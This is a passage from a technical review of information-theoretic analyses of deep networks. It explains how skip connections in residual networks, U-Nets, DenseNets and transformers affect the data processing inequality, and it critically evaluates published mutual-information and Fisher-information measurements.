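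The noise is hypothetical. The trained network uses its exact weights, so its real activations may still distinguish every input, as they may when noise is added only for measurement. The advantage here is that the noise level depends on what the task tolerates rather than on the experimenter's arbitrary choice. Low information in the weights limits effective information in the activations, but low effective information does not guarantee simple weights. F_w alone also does not determine how well a network generalises. Achille, Paolini and Soatto connect the two only approximately, through the behaviour of stochastic training.

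#### Later work

Later research on critical periods moved beyond single images. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) gave a network two input pathways, blurred the images in one, and measured usable information in the resulting representation. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) cites this line of work as evidence that early epochs affect whether a network learns to combine different sources. It notes that earlier studies did not identify the exact epoch when a critical period ends. Its method detects critical periods during training, so practitioners can stop using resource-intensive training techniques once they no longer help.

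Researchers also use the trace of F_w as a diagnostic in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the trace was lower and more stable in networks with some of their weights removed. It interprets this as a possible sign of flatter solutions and a greater capacity to keep learning.

*Speed limits for information acquisition in stochastic learning dynamics* (2026) helps connect the two uses of Fisher information. It treats the trained weights as random data and analyzes how much Fisher information they contain about a parameter θ of the process that generated the training set. Because θ affects the weights only through the training data, the weights cannot contain more Fisher information about θ than the training set does. The paper proves a limit on how quickly stochastic training can transfer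 this information into the weights, and shows that a network can acquire information about different parameters at different rates. The method needs continuous parameters, so it does not directly apply to class labels.

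## Why skip connections break the chain of layers

Information cannot rise with depth when each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry an earlier layer's output past one or more layers. The network then adds this output to a later one or concatenates them. With a skip connection, a layer can have more information about the label or a parameter than the layer just before it.

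### Where the inequality needs the chain

The chain rule of mutual information gives, for any label Y and any two layers,

I(Y;T_3) = I(Y;T_2) + I(Y;T_3|T_2) − I(Y;T_2|T_3).

The middle term on the right is what T_3 adds to T_2, and in a plain network it is zero. If T_3 also receives T_1, it can depend on details of the input missing from T_2. The middle term can then be positive, and the information rises whenever that term is larger than the last one.

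The skip connection also breaks the corresponding condition for Fisher information. Given the earlier data, the distribution of the later data must not depend on θ (Liu and Viswanath, 2005, *Two Proofs of the Fisher Information Inequality via Data Processing Arguments*). *Universal steering inequalities* (2015) gives a chain rule for Fisher information too, in which the Fisher information of two variables together equals that of the first plus the average amount the second adds once the first is known.

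Three layers are enough to show the failure. Let X be a single pixel, Gaussian with mean θ and variance 1, and let

T_1 = X, T_2 = ReLU(X), T_3 = T_1 + T_2.

At θ = 0, F is 1 in the first layer, 0.82 in the second and 1 again in the third. T_2 is zero for every negative pixel, so it loses the sizes of those pixels. But T_3 equals 2X when X is positive and X when X is negative, so T_3 determines X completely. The skip connection carried the missing information around T_2, so the network did not create any.

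The chain rule accounts for the whole difference. When T_2 is positive, T_3 is 2T_2 and adds no information. When T_2 is zero, T_3 is a negative number whose distribution still depends on θ, with Fisher information 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. This happens half the time, so it contributes half of 0.36, which is the missing 0.18. The size of the dip depends on θ. At θ = −2, almost every pixel is negative, and F drops from 1 to 0.13 and then returns to 1.

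At θ = 0, linear Fisher information, J, falls from 1 to 0.73 and then rises to 0.96. In a plain network, J can rise when a layer makes existing information easier for a linear estimator to extract. In a network with skip connections, J can also rise because a skip connection brings back information that an earlier layer lost. The random embedding that Weimar and colleagues use would recover the remaining 0.04 here, because X is a weighted sum of T_3 and |T_3|.

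Mutual information can fall and recover in the same way. Suppose the input consists of two independent fair bits, a and b, and the label is b. Let T_1 = (a, b), T_2 = (a, 0) and T_3 = T_1 + T_2 = (2a, b). The three layers have 2, 1 and 2 bits of information about the input, and 1, 0 and 1 bits about the label. If we measured only T_2, we would wrongly conclude that the network had lost all information about the label, which T_3 still determines exactly.

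### The rule of cuts

In both examples T_3 has no more information than T_1, because the network computes everything in T_3 from T_1. The same reasoning applies to any cut, meaning a set of activations that every path from the input to the later layers passes through. The activations in a cut determine everything that comes after it, so successive cuts form a Markov chain, and the data processing inequality holds between them for both mutual and Fisher information. In the three-layer example, T_1 and T_3 are each a cut. T_2 alone is not, but T_1 and T_2 together are.

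Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, proved a version of this for any network of nodes that send each other messages at discrete time steps. They had the brain in mind, but their model also covers artificial networks. In their model, a node that stores a value sends it to itself, so a skip connection is a value that is stored until a later layer uses it. They showed that all the messages at one time step, including stored values, form a chain with all those at the next.

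The proof allows nodes to add noise as long as it is independent of the source and of all earlier messages. Ordinary dropout meets this condition, but reusing one random dropout mask at two depths would violate it unless we counted the mask as part of the cut.

We have to measure the activations in a cut together, because measuring them separately can be misleading. Venkatesh and colleagues give an example with a random bit M and an independent fair bit Z. One link carries Z and another carries the XOR of M and Z. Neither link alone has any information about M, but together they determine it. Adding up the information on each link would therefore give zero bits at this step and a full bit at the next. If two links each carried a copy of M, we would count two bits instead of one. Information about M can be copied or deleted at any node, so it isn't conserved the way water in pipes is.

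When every node is noisy, there is also a limit on how much an extra path can help. Suppose that node v can preserve at most a share η_v of the information in its inputs, and that we delete each node at random with probability 1 − η_v. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) proves that the share of the source's information that reaches a given node is at most the probability that an unbroken path from the source to that node remains. With three layers in a row and η = ½ for each, all three must survive, so at most 1/8 of the information reaches the last one. If a skip connection links the first layer directly to the third, only those two must survive, and the limit doubles to 1/4. For noiseless layers that lose nothing, η is 1, so the bound doesn't restrict how much information gets through.

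### Residual networks, U-Nets and dense networks

A residual network consists of blocks that each add something to their own input. In the notation of *Convolutional Networks with Adaptive Inference Graphs* (2017), with slightly different letters, block ℓ computes

x_ℓ = x_{ℓ−1} + f_ℓ(x_{ℓ−1}),

where f_ℓ usually contains two or three layers. The next block receives x_ℓ and nothing else, since both its layers and its skip connection start from there. The states x_0, x_1, x_2 and so on therefore form a chain, and information cannot rise from one to the next.

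Some residual networks apply another activation function after the addition, as in the form that *Connections between Numerical Algorithms for PDEs and Neural Networks* (2021) describes, and pass the result to the next block. If this function is ReLU, the block's output doesn't include the size of any negative sum, because no skip connection bypasses the ReLU. The sum before the ReLU is also a cut, so comparing it with the output shows how much information the ReLU loses.

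Activations inside a residual block, however, do not form a chain with the block's output, x_ℓ. Suppose the block has two layers, h_1 and h_2. The input, h_1 and h_2 form a chain, so information cannot increase from the input to h_1 or from h_1 to h_2. But x_ℓ also receives the input directly, so it can have more information than h_2. The three-layer example is such a block, with T_2 inside it.

A U-Net is a network that assigns a label to every pixel of an image. Its first half shrinks the image step by step, and its second half enlarges it again. Skip connections carry the early layers' outputs, called feature maps, to the second half. In *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets*, Lee and Bajić (2021) studied a 23-layer U-Net in which layers 1, 3, 5 and 7 feed layers 20, 17, 14 and 11 respectively. They expected the inequality to fail at those later layers, and their measurements did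 rise there early in training.

A cut through this network must include every map that a later layer still takes as input. At layer 9, the cut consists of layers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. At layer 11 it consists of layers 1, 3, 5 and 11, and at layer 17 it consists of only layers 1 and 17. From layer 20 onwards, a single layer is a cut again.

Skip connections are most numerous in the networks of *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (2016). Each layer in a block receives the feature maps of all earlier layers in that block and adds k new ones, with k = 32 in the networks for ImageNet. The cut after any layer is therefore all the maps so far. Because each layer computes its new maps from the ones already there, the mutual and Fisher information that the maps carry about the image stays constant throughout the block, although the new maps may make that information easier to use. The paper's claim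 that k regulates how much new information each layer contributes therefore can't be true of either measure.

The network can lose information only between blocks, in layers that *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (2020) calls transition layers. These combine the maps into the same number or fewer, then average each 2 × 2 group of neighbouring values. If a block ends with 256 maps of 56 × 56 values and the transition layer halves the number of maps, about 800,000 values become about 100,000. Each transition layer's output is a cut on its own, so the outputs of successive transition layers form a chain.

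The layers of a residual network therefore fail to form a Markov chain only if they include those inside the blocks. Weimar and colleagues write that the layers of a ResNet "do not show the Markov chain structure" on which their analysis relied, and leave such networks to future work. But they could apply their method unchanged to the states after each addition, where the data processing inequality would hold.

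Alomrani goes further and argues that residual connections prevent hidden layers from being bottlenecks. But the states between blocks are still bottlenecks, because all information about the input has to pass through them. In *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?*, Darlow and Storkey (2019) measured a residual network only at four layers that no skip connection bypassed, so they in effect followed the rule of cuts. The rule also applies to transformers, but a cut there must include every position in the text, because attention moves information between positions.

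### Addition can erase information

A skip connection that concatenates an earlier output with a later one retains everything in the earlier output, but one that adds them may not. For example, if f(x) = −x, the sum x + f(x) is zero for every input, so the block erases all information about the input. A less extreme case is the three-layer example with ReLU(X) subtracted instead of added. T_3 is then zero for every positive pixel, and its Fisher information at θ = 0 is 0.82, the same as that of T_2.

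Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, give a simple condition under which a residual block loses nothing. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of f, the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs. The block is invertible if L is less than 1. In that case f cannot close the gap between two different inputs x and x′, because

‖[x + f(x)] − [x′ + f(x′)]‖ ≥ (1 − L)‖x − x′‖.

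To recover x from the block's output y, we start with y as the guess and repeatedly replace the guess with y minus f of the guess. Suppose f(x) = x/2 and the input is 4, so the output is 6. The guesses are 6, 3, 4.5, 3.75, 4.125 and so on, and the error halves each time. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) notes that a stack of such blocks is invertible too, so mutual and Fisher information stay constant through the stack.

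The bound allows an invertible block with L = 0.9 to shrink some distances by a factor of ten, so it can produce strong geometric compression without losing any information.

The condition L < 1 is sufficient for invertibility but not necessary. In the three-layer example, f is ReLU, which has L = 1, and the block is still invertible. *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* (2023) uses a broader condition, under which a function is invertible if it never shrinks a distance below some fixed positive fraction of the original. x + ReLU(x) meets this condition because it doesn't shrink distances at all. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still gives L < 1 as the condition for inverting a residual layer. That condition is practical because designers can enforce it by limiting how much each weight matrix stretches its input.

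Behrmann and colleagues trained 54-block networks with such limits on colour photographs, using an invertible method to reduce the resolution. A limit of 0.9 per weight matrix hardly affected accuracy. The error was 6.78% on ten classes and 24.58% on 100 classes, compared with 6.69% and 23.97% for the same network without a limit. A limit of 0.5 raised the errors to 8.71% and 29.45%.

They also tested whether training without a constraint produces invertible blocks. They tried to reconstruct the input images from each trained network's features, using 100 rounds of guessing per block. This worked for a network trained on handwritten digits but failed for those trained on colour photographs. They concluded that invertibility without a constraint is possible but unlikely, and hard to predict.

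However, a failed reconstruction does not prove that information was lost. If f(x) = 5x, the block outputs 6x, and dividing by 6 recovers the input. But for an input of 1, the guesses are 6, −24, 126 and so on, and never converge. The experiment shows that the unconstrained blocks did not all satisfy the condition, but not how much information, if any, they lost.

### Skip models as learnable Markov chains

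*Rethinking Skip Connection Model as a Learnable Markov Chain* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2022) bases a training method on the fact that each residual state depends only on the one before. It treats every residual addition as one step of a chain, so a transformer block counts as two steps because its attention and feed-forward parts each have their own skip connection.

Let z_ℓ = f_ℓ(x_{ℓ−1}) be the step that block ℓ adds, and let g_ℓ be the gradient of the loss with respect to x_ℓ. In practice, the method measures a chain's efficiency as the average cosine of the angle between z_ℓ and −g_ℓ. A value of 1 means that every block moves the state in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

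This cosine measures direction, not how much information survives. An invertible block loses no information, whether its cosine is positive, zero or negative. Calling the network a Markov chain also adds little, because the states of any feedforward network form one if each state includes everything that later layers receive from earlier ones.

Chen and colleagues call the training method a penal connection. It takes one extra line of code, which replaces the gradient g_ℓ that reaches z_ℓ with g_ℓ + τz_ℓ, where τ is a small positive number. This works like a penalty on the squared length of z_ℓ, so the blocks learn to take smaller steps. Chen and colleagues report better results in translation and image recognition.

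This penalty is loosely linked to an efficient chain. The derivation starts by adding the square of the efficiency to the loss, which discourages high efficiency, on the assumption that very high values harm training. Several approximations then turn this term into the penalty on step length. The improvements are evidence that limiting step length can help, but they don't establish that the chain view explains why.

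Smaller steps do not guarantee that the blocks preserve information. For example, adding f(x) = 0.01 sin(1000x) to x never changes x by more than 0.01, but the slope of f can be as low as −10. The sum x + f(x) therefore rises and falls repeatedly as x increases, so several different inputs produce the same output.

### What it costs to restore the chain

Measuring whole cuts restores the inequality, but the states can become very large. In the U-Net, every cut from layer 1 to layer 19 includes the maps of layer 1. A single map at the full resolution of 128 × 128 has 16,384 values, so its covariance matrix has about 268 million entries. The variance formula for linear Fisher information would require more than 8,000 images at each parameter value to apply, and many more to give a precise estimate. Mutual information would be even harder to estimate, because the number of samples needed can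 grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Even a perfect measurement of these cuts would reveal little. In a noiseless U-Net, layer 1 determines all the other layers in each cut, so the information in the cut is constant from layer 1 to layer 19, even if the layers in between compute nothing useful. Measuring single layers avoids this problem, but then the inequality only guarantees that no layer has more information than layer 1.

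In a plain network, later layers can't recover information about the label that an earlier layer has lost. With skip connections, a loss at one layer may not matter, because the information can bypass that layer. *Convolutional Networks with Adaptive Inference Graphs* cites a study which found that almost any single layer could be removed from a trained residual network without harming its performance. A severe loss inside one of those layers would therefore be weak evidence of a loss in the network as a whole.

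We can avoid most of this problem in residual networks by measuring them between blocks. The state after an addition is no larger than the block's input and is a cut on its own, so any information missing from it is also missing from everything that follows.

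## Measurements in U-Nets and residual networks

Researchers have measured mutual information in a U-Net and in several residual networks, with conflicting results. Information about the input rose and then fell during training in some networks, but kept rising or hardly changed in others. The studies measured different layers and used different methods, which explains much of the disagreement.

### Predicting which skips a U-Net needs

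Lee and Bajić trained their 23-layer U-Net to mark cell nuclei in microscope images of 128 × 128 pixels. They used 605 of their 670 images for training. The network labels every pixel as nucleus or background, so it has 2^16,384 possible outputs, far too many for estimating mutual information. Lee and Bajić therefore sorted the labelled images, called masks, into 64 groups of similar shape and used the group as the label Y. Information about Y could then be at most 6 bits, but in practice it reached about 3 because the groups differed in size.

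They measured the information at each layer separately over 10,000 epochs, using the noise-adding estimator of Saxe and colleagues. Binned estimates gave similar curves. Early in training, the information fell towards the middle of the network and rose again at layers 11, 14, 17 and 20, where the skip connections arrive.

Lee and Bajić used these curves to predict which skips the network could do without. Layer 17 reached 3 bits of information about Y within roughly 1,000 epochs, so they reasoned that layer 20 no longer needed the skip from layer 1. Layer 14 had about 2 bits at epoch 1,000 and reached 3 later, so longer training should also make the skip from layer 3 unnecessary. Layer 11 had only about 1.5 bits at the end of training, so they expected the network to need the skip from layer 5. They then trained four networks and compared how well each network's predicted masks overlapped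 with the true ones.

| Skips removed | Epochs needed to reach the best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 2,000 to 3,000 |
| 1 → 20 | 2,000 to 3,000 |
| 1 → 20 and 3 → 17 | About 8,000 |
| 1 → 20, 3 → 17 and 5 → 14 | Not reached in 10,000 |

The predictions were correct, but the test was not very demanding, because removing more skips would probably have slowed training whatever the measurements had shown. Lee and Bajić always removed the skips in the same order, starting with the one from layer 1. To show that the measurements identify the right skips, they would also have needed to show that removing only the skip from layer 5 did more harm than removing only the one from layer 1. They report one network of each kind and checked accuracy on only 65 images.

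The estimates are also doubtful. Three bits can identify a mask's group but not the outline of every nucleus, and the skip from layer 1 carries the finest detail. Lee and Bajić describe the rise to 3 bits in layers 1 and 2 within a few epochs as fast learning, but a noiseless first layer almost certainly had all the information about Y from the start. The early rise more likely reflects the activations spreading out relative to the estimator's noise.

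In other experiments, networks did clearly worse without skips. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) compares a U-Net with a network without skips on small, tightly packed shapes. The average overlap with the true shapes was 0.943 for the U-Net and 0.870 for the other network. *AI4Plasma I* (2026) used U-Nets to reconstruct fields in a plasma, and removing the skips increased the error whether the networks were trained on 25, 200 or 780 examples. In *TopoU-Net* (2026), which extends the design to graphs and similar data, removing the skips lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 percentage points on three datasets where the middle of the network was extremely narrow, and by less on datasets where the middle was not so narrow.

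These results are compatible with those of Lee and Bajić, who never removed the skip from layer 7 and trained for an unusually long time. The results suggest that skips matter most when shrinking the image loses detail that the task requires. *U-REPA* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about networks that generate images. It attributes U-Nets' fast training mainly to the shrinking, and finds that skips make up for the lost information.

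### One skip in a small network

Alomrani repeated the 2017 experiment with a skip connection. The network had six hidden layers of 10, 7, 3, 3, 3 and 3 units, and the skip added the output of layer 3 to the input of layer 5. Alomrani trained it once, for about 8,000 epochs, and measured binned information at 300 of them. Measuring took about 30 times as long as training. Layer 5 had more information about the input than layer 4 during the fitting phase, and then took longer to compress.

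Alomrani concluded that the bottleneck account fails to explain the success of residual networks. If compression causes good generalisation and skip connections delay compression, networks with skip connections should take longer to generalise. But residual networks train well and are very accurate, so some part of the account must be wrong.

The experiment gives this argument little support. Alomrani did not train a network with the same layers but no skip connection, so the slower compression may have had another cause, such as the layer widths or the random starting weights. If the network used tanh, as in 2017, the difference between layers 4 and 5 probably shows only that the activations of layer 5 were more spread out.

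Six hidden layers are also too few to test residual networks for their intended purpose. They were invented for training much deeper networks, in which adding layers can increase even the training error. Alomrani's network reached 93.9% test accuracy, but without a comparison we can't tell whether the skip helped.

The conclusion is still partly right. Mutual information measures what a layer retains, not how easily gradient descent finds good weights, so the information plane cannot explain an advantage in optimisation. The assumption that compression causes generalisation had also already failed in simpler networks without skip connections.

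### Recovering images from a residual network

Darlow and Storkey studied a 21-layer residual network that classified small colour photographs. They trained a second network to reconstruct each photograph from the first network's activations, instead of binning the activations. They took the activations from the end of each of the first network's three stages and from the output of a final averaging step.

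Their decoder, a PixelCNN++, predicts an image one pixel at a time from the pixels before it and from the activations T. It therefore assigns a probability q(x|T) to every possible image x. This gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(X;T) ≥ H(X) + E[log q(X|T)].

The bound is lower than I(X;T) by the average divergence between the true distribution of images given T and the decoder's distribution. Suppose there are four equally likely images and the activations T fully determine the image, so I(X;T) is 2 bits. A decoder that always gives the right image a probability of 0.8 yields a bound of 2 + log₂ 0.8, or about 1.68 bits.

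Nobody knows the entropy H(X) of natural photographs, but it is constant during training, so Darlow and Storkey could still follow changes in the bound. Their dataset, CINIC-10, has 270,000 images in three equal parts. They used one part to train the residual network, another to train the decoders and the last to calculate the bound, so that a decoder could not score well by memorising images.

The bound rose for the first 5 to 10 epochs of 200 and then fell. This fitting phase took up 2.5% to 5% of training, similar to the 3.5% in the 2017 experiment, though Darlow and Storkey describe it as longer than that experiment had suggested. From its peak, the bound fell by 267 nats at the end of the network's second stage, 120 nats at the end of the third and 67 nats after the averaging. The deepest layer began to compress first and compressed least. Information about the class, which Darlow and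 Storkey measured by retraining the rest of the network from each layer, kept rising.

These losses are small compared with the information in an image. A PixelCNN++ without access to any activations needed 3.58 bits for each of an image's 3,072 colour values, or about 7,600 nats per image. The three losses are about 3.5%, 1.6% and 0.9% of that amount. The largest loss occurred in a layer with 8,192 activations, more than twice the number of colour values in the image, so the layer was wide enough to keep the information.

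Darlow and Storkey also generated images from the activations, which shows what kind of detail changed. At epoch 10, images generated from the third stage still had the original background colours. At epoch 200, the colours of cars, trucks and backgrounds varied, but the images still showed the right kind of object. Some irrelevant detail survived, such as the trees behind a truck. The untrained network retained more information in this layer than the trained one, but its images depicted their classes poorly.

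The main weakness is that the bound can fall without a loss of information if the activations become harder to decode. Darlow and Storkey acknowledge that it essentially measures usable information. The decoders were still improving after 250 epochs, although each took about 15 days to train. A fall of 67 nats is only 0.03 bits per colour value, so small differences in decoder training could matter. Darlow and Storkey also trained the residual network with weight decay, which had caused clear compression in the small ReLU networks of Chelombiev and colleagues.

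#### Compression in an autoencoder

They then trained the same architecture as an autoencoder, which has to reproduce its input, and the bound again rose and fell. This is surprising because everything in the image is relevant to the task. The narrowest layer also lost information about the class.

Darlow and Storkey suggest that the autoencoder learned a representation that was easier to decode, even if that meant losing some information. The two models' different training goals may also have contributed. The autoencoder minimised squared error, which depends mostly on large differences in brightness and colour. The PixelCNN++ bound depends on how predictable every colour value is, so faint texture can account for many nats. An autoencoder could therefore reproduce images more accurately while losing information by this measure. Under either explanation, a fall in the bound alone does not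 show that a network is discarding information its task doesn't need.

### Synergy in place of compression

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, trained residual networks of 20, 56, 80 and 110 layers on colour photographs. The standard measure, I(X;T), showed little or no compression at any depth. They then replaced it with a measure based on synergy, the information that several features provide together but not separately. For features X¹ to Xᴺ, they define

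Syn(X→Y) = I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σᵢ [I(X⁻ⁱ;Y) + I(Xⁱ;Y)],

where X⁻ⁱ means all the features except the i-th. Suppose the features are two independent random bits. If Y is their XOR, neither bit alone reveals anything about Y, and the synergy is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If Y is the pair of bits, each provides one of the two bits and the synergy is 2 − 2 = 0. If both features are copies of a one-bit label, the synergy is 1 − 2 = −1, and the negative sign indicates redundancy.

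In their generalised bottleneck, a network should maximise

I(Z;Y) − (1/2βN) Σᵢ [I(X⁻ⁱ;Q) + I(Xⁱ;Q)].

Z is the network's output, and the variable Q gives extra weight to outputs and labels that occur together more often than they would by chance. The sum, called the complexity term, is small when neither single features nor sets with one feature missing contain much information about Q. Westphal and colleagues count a fall in this term as compression, and by this measure the residual networks did compress. The term fell throughout training in the 20-layer network, while the deeper networks began to show separate phases.

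#### What the estimates can detect

Westphal and colleagues estimated the standard measure, I(X;T), only at the network's ten final outputs, using 5,000 training images and 30 bins per output. With 30¹⁰ possible combinations of bins, the estimate probably saturated near log₂ 5,000, or 12.3 bits, whether or not the network compressed.

The new measure has a similar problem. Each image was reduced to 50 features, again with 30 bins each, to make the measure computable. After one feature is removed, the other 49 probably still identify almost every image, so the estimate of I(X⁻ⁱ;Q) is close to the entropy of Q. Much of the complexity term may therefore reflect how varied the network's outputs are rather than how the network combines features.

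The result also depended on the estimator. When Westphal and colleagues repeated the experiment with a kernel estimator and with one based on Gaussian distributions, neither the standard nor the new measure gave interpretable results for residual networks. They describe the agreement among the three methods as strong support, but that description is fairer for their small networks than for the residual networks.

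They also tested BERT, a pretrained language model, while training it to sort news headlines into four topics. Its paths on the information plane varied widely between runs. Three epochs of training on random labels, which they call unlearning, moved the runs to a common starting point. Training on the real labels then produced more coherent paths with both measures, so the improvement came from the unlearning rather than the new measure. The features were the arbitrary code numbers of word pieces, so each of the 30 bins combined about a thousand unrelated word pieces.

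#### A different question

Westphal and colleagues argue that synergistic functions generalise better, partly because they respond less to noise. But their own example of a highly synergistic function, the XOR of many bits, changes whenever a single bit changes, so its output can be extremely sensitive to noise even if it is independent of the noise on average.

Their evidence from residual networks is a correlation of −0.79 between synergy and the generalisation gap, across depths from 20 to 110 layers. Synergy here means the share of a network's output that depends on how the researchers randomly cropped and flipped the training images. A network that output only the crop, regardless of the image, would get the highest possible score. This synergy is also a different quantity from the complexity term.

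To link the new theory to the old one, they prove that the original objective is never larger than the new one if the network predicts every label correctly. But under that assumption Z, Y and Q are all the same, so the complexity term depends only on the data and has the same value for every perfect network, however it processes its input.

The new measure therefore does not test Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's claim that hidden layers discard information about the input, because its complexity term does not include a hidden layer. It could show that a network relies less on individual features as it learns, which would be worth knowing if the estimates were reliable. But it would not show whether or where information disappears between the input and the output.

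### Inside residual blocks

Several newer studies took measurements inside the blocks. Lyu, Wu and Du (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition*, trained a ResNet-18 for 1,000 epochs on colour photographs. They measured a layer's entropy from the similarities between its activations for different images. In the layers they plotted, one of them inside a residual block, entropy rose and then fell, while information about the label kept rising. This kind of estimate is sensitive to clustering, as in the study of VGG16 by Wickstrøm and colleagues.

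Lyu and colleagues also compared each layer during training with the layers of the finished network. In both the ResNet-18 and a network without skips, the early layers approached their final form quickly and the deep layers much later. They therefore trained a ResNet-18 one block at a time, giving each block its own small classifier and a penalty on entropy. Each block included its skip connection, so its output was a cut. On a dataset with 100 classes, the network reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for an earlier blockwise method without the penalty and 75.6% for ordinary training. Explicitly encouraging compression may therefore help blockwise training, but this result is not evidence that ordinary training works by compression.

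Spiridonov and colleagues found that the narrow layers inside blocks lose the most information. Each block in a ResNet-50 reduces the number of channels, applies a 3 × 3 convolution, then expands the number of channels again. A skip connection bypasses all three layers. A linear decoder recovered almost all of the expanding layers' input at every depth. For the reducing layers, it recovered 84% of their input's variance near the start of the network and less further on.

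Training had little effect on these losses. On average, the trained layers of the ResNet-50 retained 0.3 percentage points less of their input's variance than layers with random weights. In a ResNet-18 the trained layers retained 0.6 points more. Both differences are smaller than the method can reliably detect. In ResNet-18s trained on smaller photographs, the trained layers retained 3.5 to 3.9 points more.

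### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Where they measured | What counted as the input | Estimator | Input information during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Bajić | All 23 layers separately | At most 670 images | Added noise; bins | Rose |
| Alomrani | Six hidden layers separately | 4,096 binary patterns | Bins | Rose, then fell |
| Darlow and Storkey | Points that no skip bypasses | Photographs in general | Image-generating decoder | Rose, then fell |
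| Westphal and colleagues, standard measure | Ten final outputs | 5,000 photographs | Bins | Hardly changed |
| Lyu and colleagues | A layer inside a block; the final layer | The previous layer's output | Similarities between activations | Rose, then fell |

Darlow and Storkey's results conflict most sharply with those of Westphal and colleagues, though both groups trained residual networks on small colour photographs. Their different definitions of the input may be enough to explain the conflict. Picking one image out of 5,000 takes only 8.5 nats, so an estimate based on 5,000 images could never show a loss of 67 nats. A layer could lose the colour of every car and still produce different activations for all 5,000 photographs. The decoder measures how much of a photograph's detail can be predicted from the activations, and this amount can fall long before two photographs become indistinguishable.

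The choice of layer matters most in the U-Net and in Alomrani's network, where a low value in a single layer may mean only that the information took another path. Darlow and Storkey avoided this problem, but their measurements at four points cannot show what happens within a stage.

The estimates also depend on different things. Those made with added noise or bins depend on the distances between activations, while those made with a decoder depend on how easy the activations are to interpret. None of these studies established that the true mutual information fell. Darlow and Storkey provide the best evidence that a residual network makes irrelevant detail harder to recover as it learns, because they used separate data for each step and measured at cuts. But the autoencoder result makes it harder to attribute this change to the demands of classification.

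### Fisher information in networks with skips

Fisher information could avoid some of these problems, but as of December 2026 nobody seems to have tracked it through a network with skip connections during training, which Weimar and colleagues left to future work.

The closest work is by Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, who compared the layers of different networks, including ResNet-18s, by their sensitivity to small changes in an image. They assumed that every layer has Gaussian noise with a constant covariance Σ. If D is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the image, the Fisher information is

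F = DᵀΣ⁻¹D.

They averaged this matrix over many images to summarise which changes a layer amplifies or suppresses. As in Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's experiments, the noise is in the layer, not the data, so larger activations are enough to raise F. The average therefore cannot show how much of the Fisher information in the data reaches a layer.

Two other papers apply Fisher information to residual networks for different purposes. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) limits how much each block can amplify a small change in its input. *Fisher Information and Natural Gradient Learning of Random Deep Networks* (2018) studies Fisher information about the weights.

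A first measurement could use a small residual network that estimates an object's position from noisy images. Repeating the measurement during training would show whether the layers inside the blocks start to lose less of F, or whether the network still needs its skip connections to preserve the information those layers lose.

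## Transformers and language models

Like a residual network, a transformer has skip connections, but it also moves information between parts of its input. The information in one part can therefore rise or fall with depth while the total stays the same. Researchers have measured information in large language models throughout training, and one group concluded that these models learn an almost optimal compression of their training data. The measurements show that the models' internal geometry changes, but they do not establish that the compression is optimal or that the models lose information.

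### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector, and then predicts the next token. For example, it should give "sun" a high probability after "The Earth revolves around the" (Chedid, 2026, *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*).

Each block of a transformer adds two updates to the vector at every position in the text. The running sum at a position is its residual stream. The first update comes from attention, which calculates a query q, a key k and a value v from each position's vector. Position i then receives a weighted average of the values,

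update_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j,

where the weights w_ij are positive and sum to 1. The weight is largest for the positions j whose keys best match the query of position i. Most blocks contain several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different learned weights. The second update comes from a small feedforward network that processes each position separately, so attention is the only step that moves information between positions. In models that generate text from left to right, a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions.

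The streams at all positions after a block together form a cut, so neither their mutual information nor their Fisher information can rise from one block to the next.

The stream at a single position is not a cut. Suppose two positions start with independent fair bits, a and b, and attention adds 2a to the second stream, which becomes b + 2a. The second stream's information about a rises from zero to one bit, but the two streams together still have two bits. If a later update erased a from the first stream, that stream would lose one bit, but the network would still have both bits in the second stream.

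### Early measurements of single tokens

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained transformers with the same architecture on translation, next-token prediction, and masked language modelling, in which the model restores hidden or replaced tokens. They collected vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters, and calculated mutual information from each vector's cluster number.

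In the next-token model, a vector's information about its own input token fell with depth. In the masked model, it fell and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues noted that an entire layer could not regain information this way, and suggested that the vector recovered it from other tokens. But clustering has the same weakness as binning, so the rise may only mean that the vectors of different tokens moved further apart.

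Their second test is more convincing. They replaced some tokens with random ones. At those positions, information about the replacement token fell with depth, while information about the original token rose. The original was no longer in the input there, so any information about it had to come from the context.

### Soft entropy

Clustering is too slow for a large model with many layers and saved training stages, and binning every unit takes too much memory. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) therefore used soft entropy, a faster method from Conklin's thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025).

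They first scale every token's vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters. They draw 100 random reference directions and calculate the cosine of the angle between each token's vector and each reference direction. They divide the cosines by a small number, the temperature, and convert the results into 100 positive shares per token that sum to 1. The closest reference directions get the largest shares. Averaging the shares over all tokens in the sample gives a distribution over the 100 directions. The entropy of this distribution, divided by log 100, lies between 0 and 1 and is high when the vectors point in many different directions.

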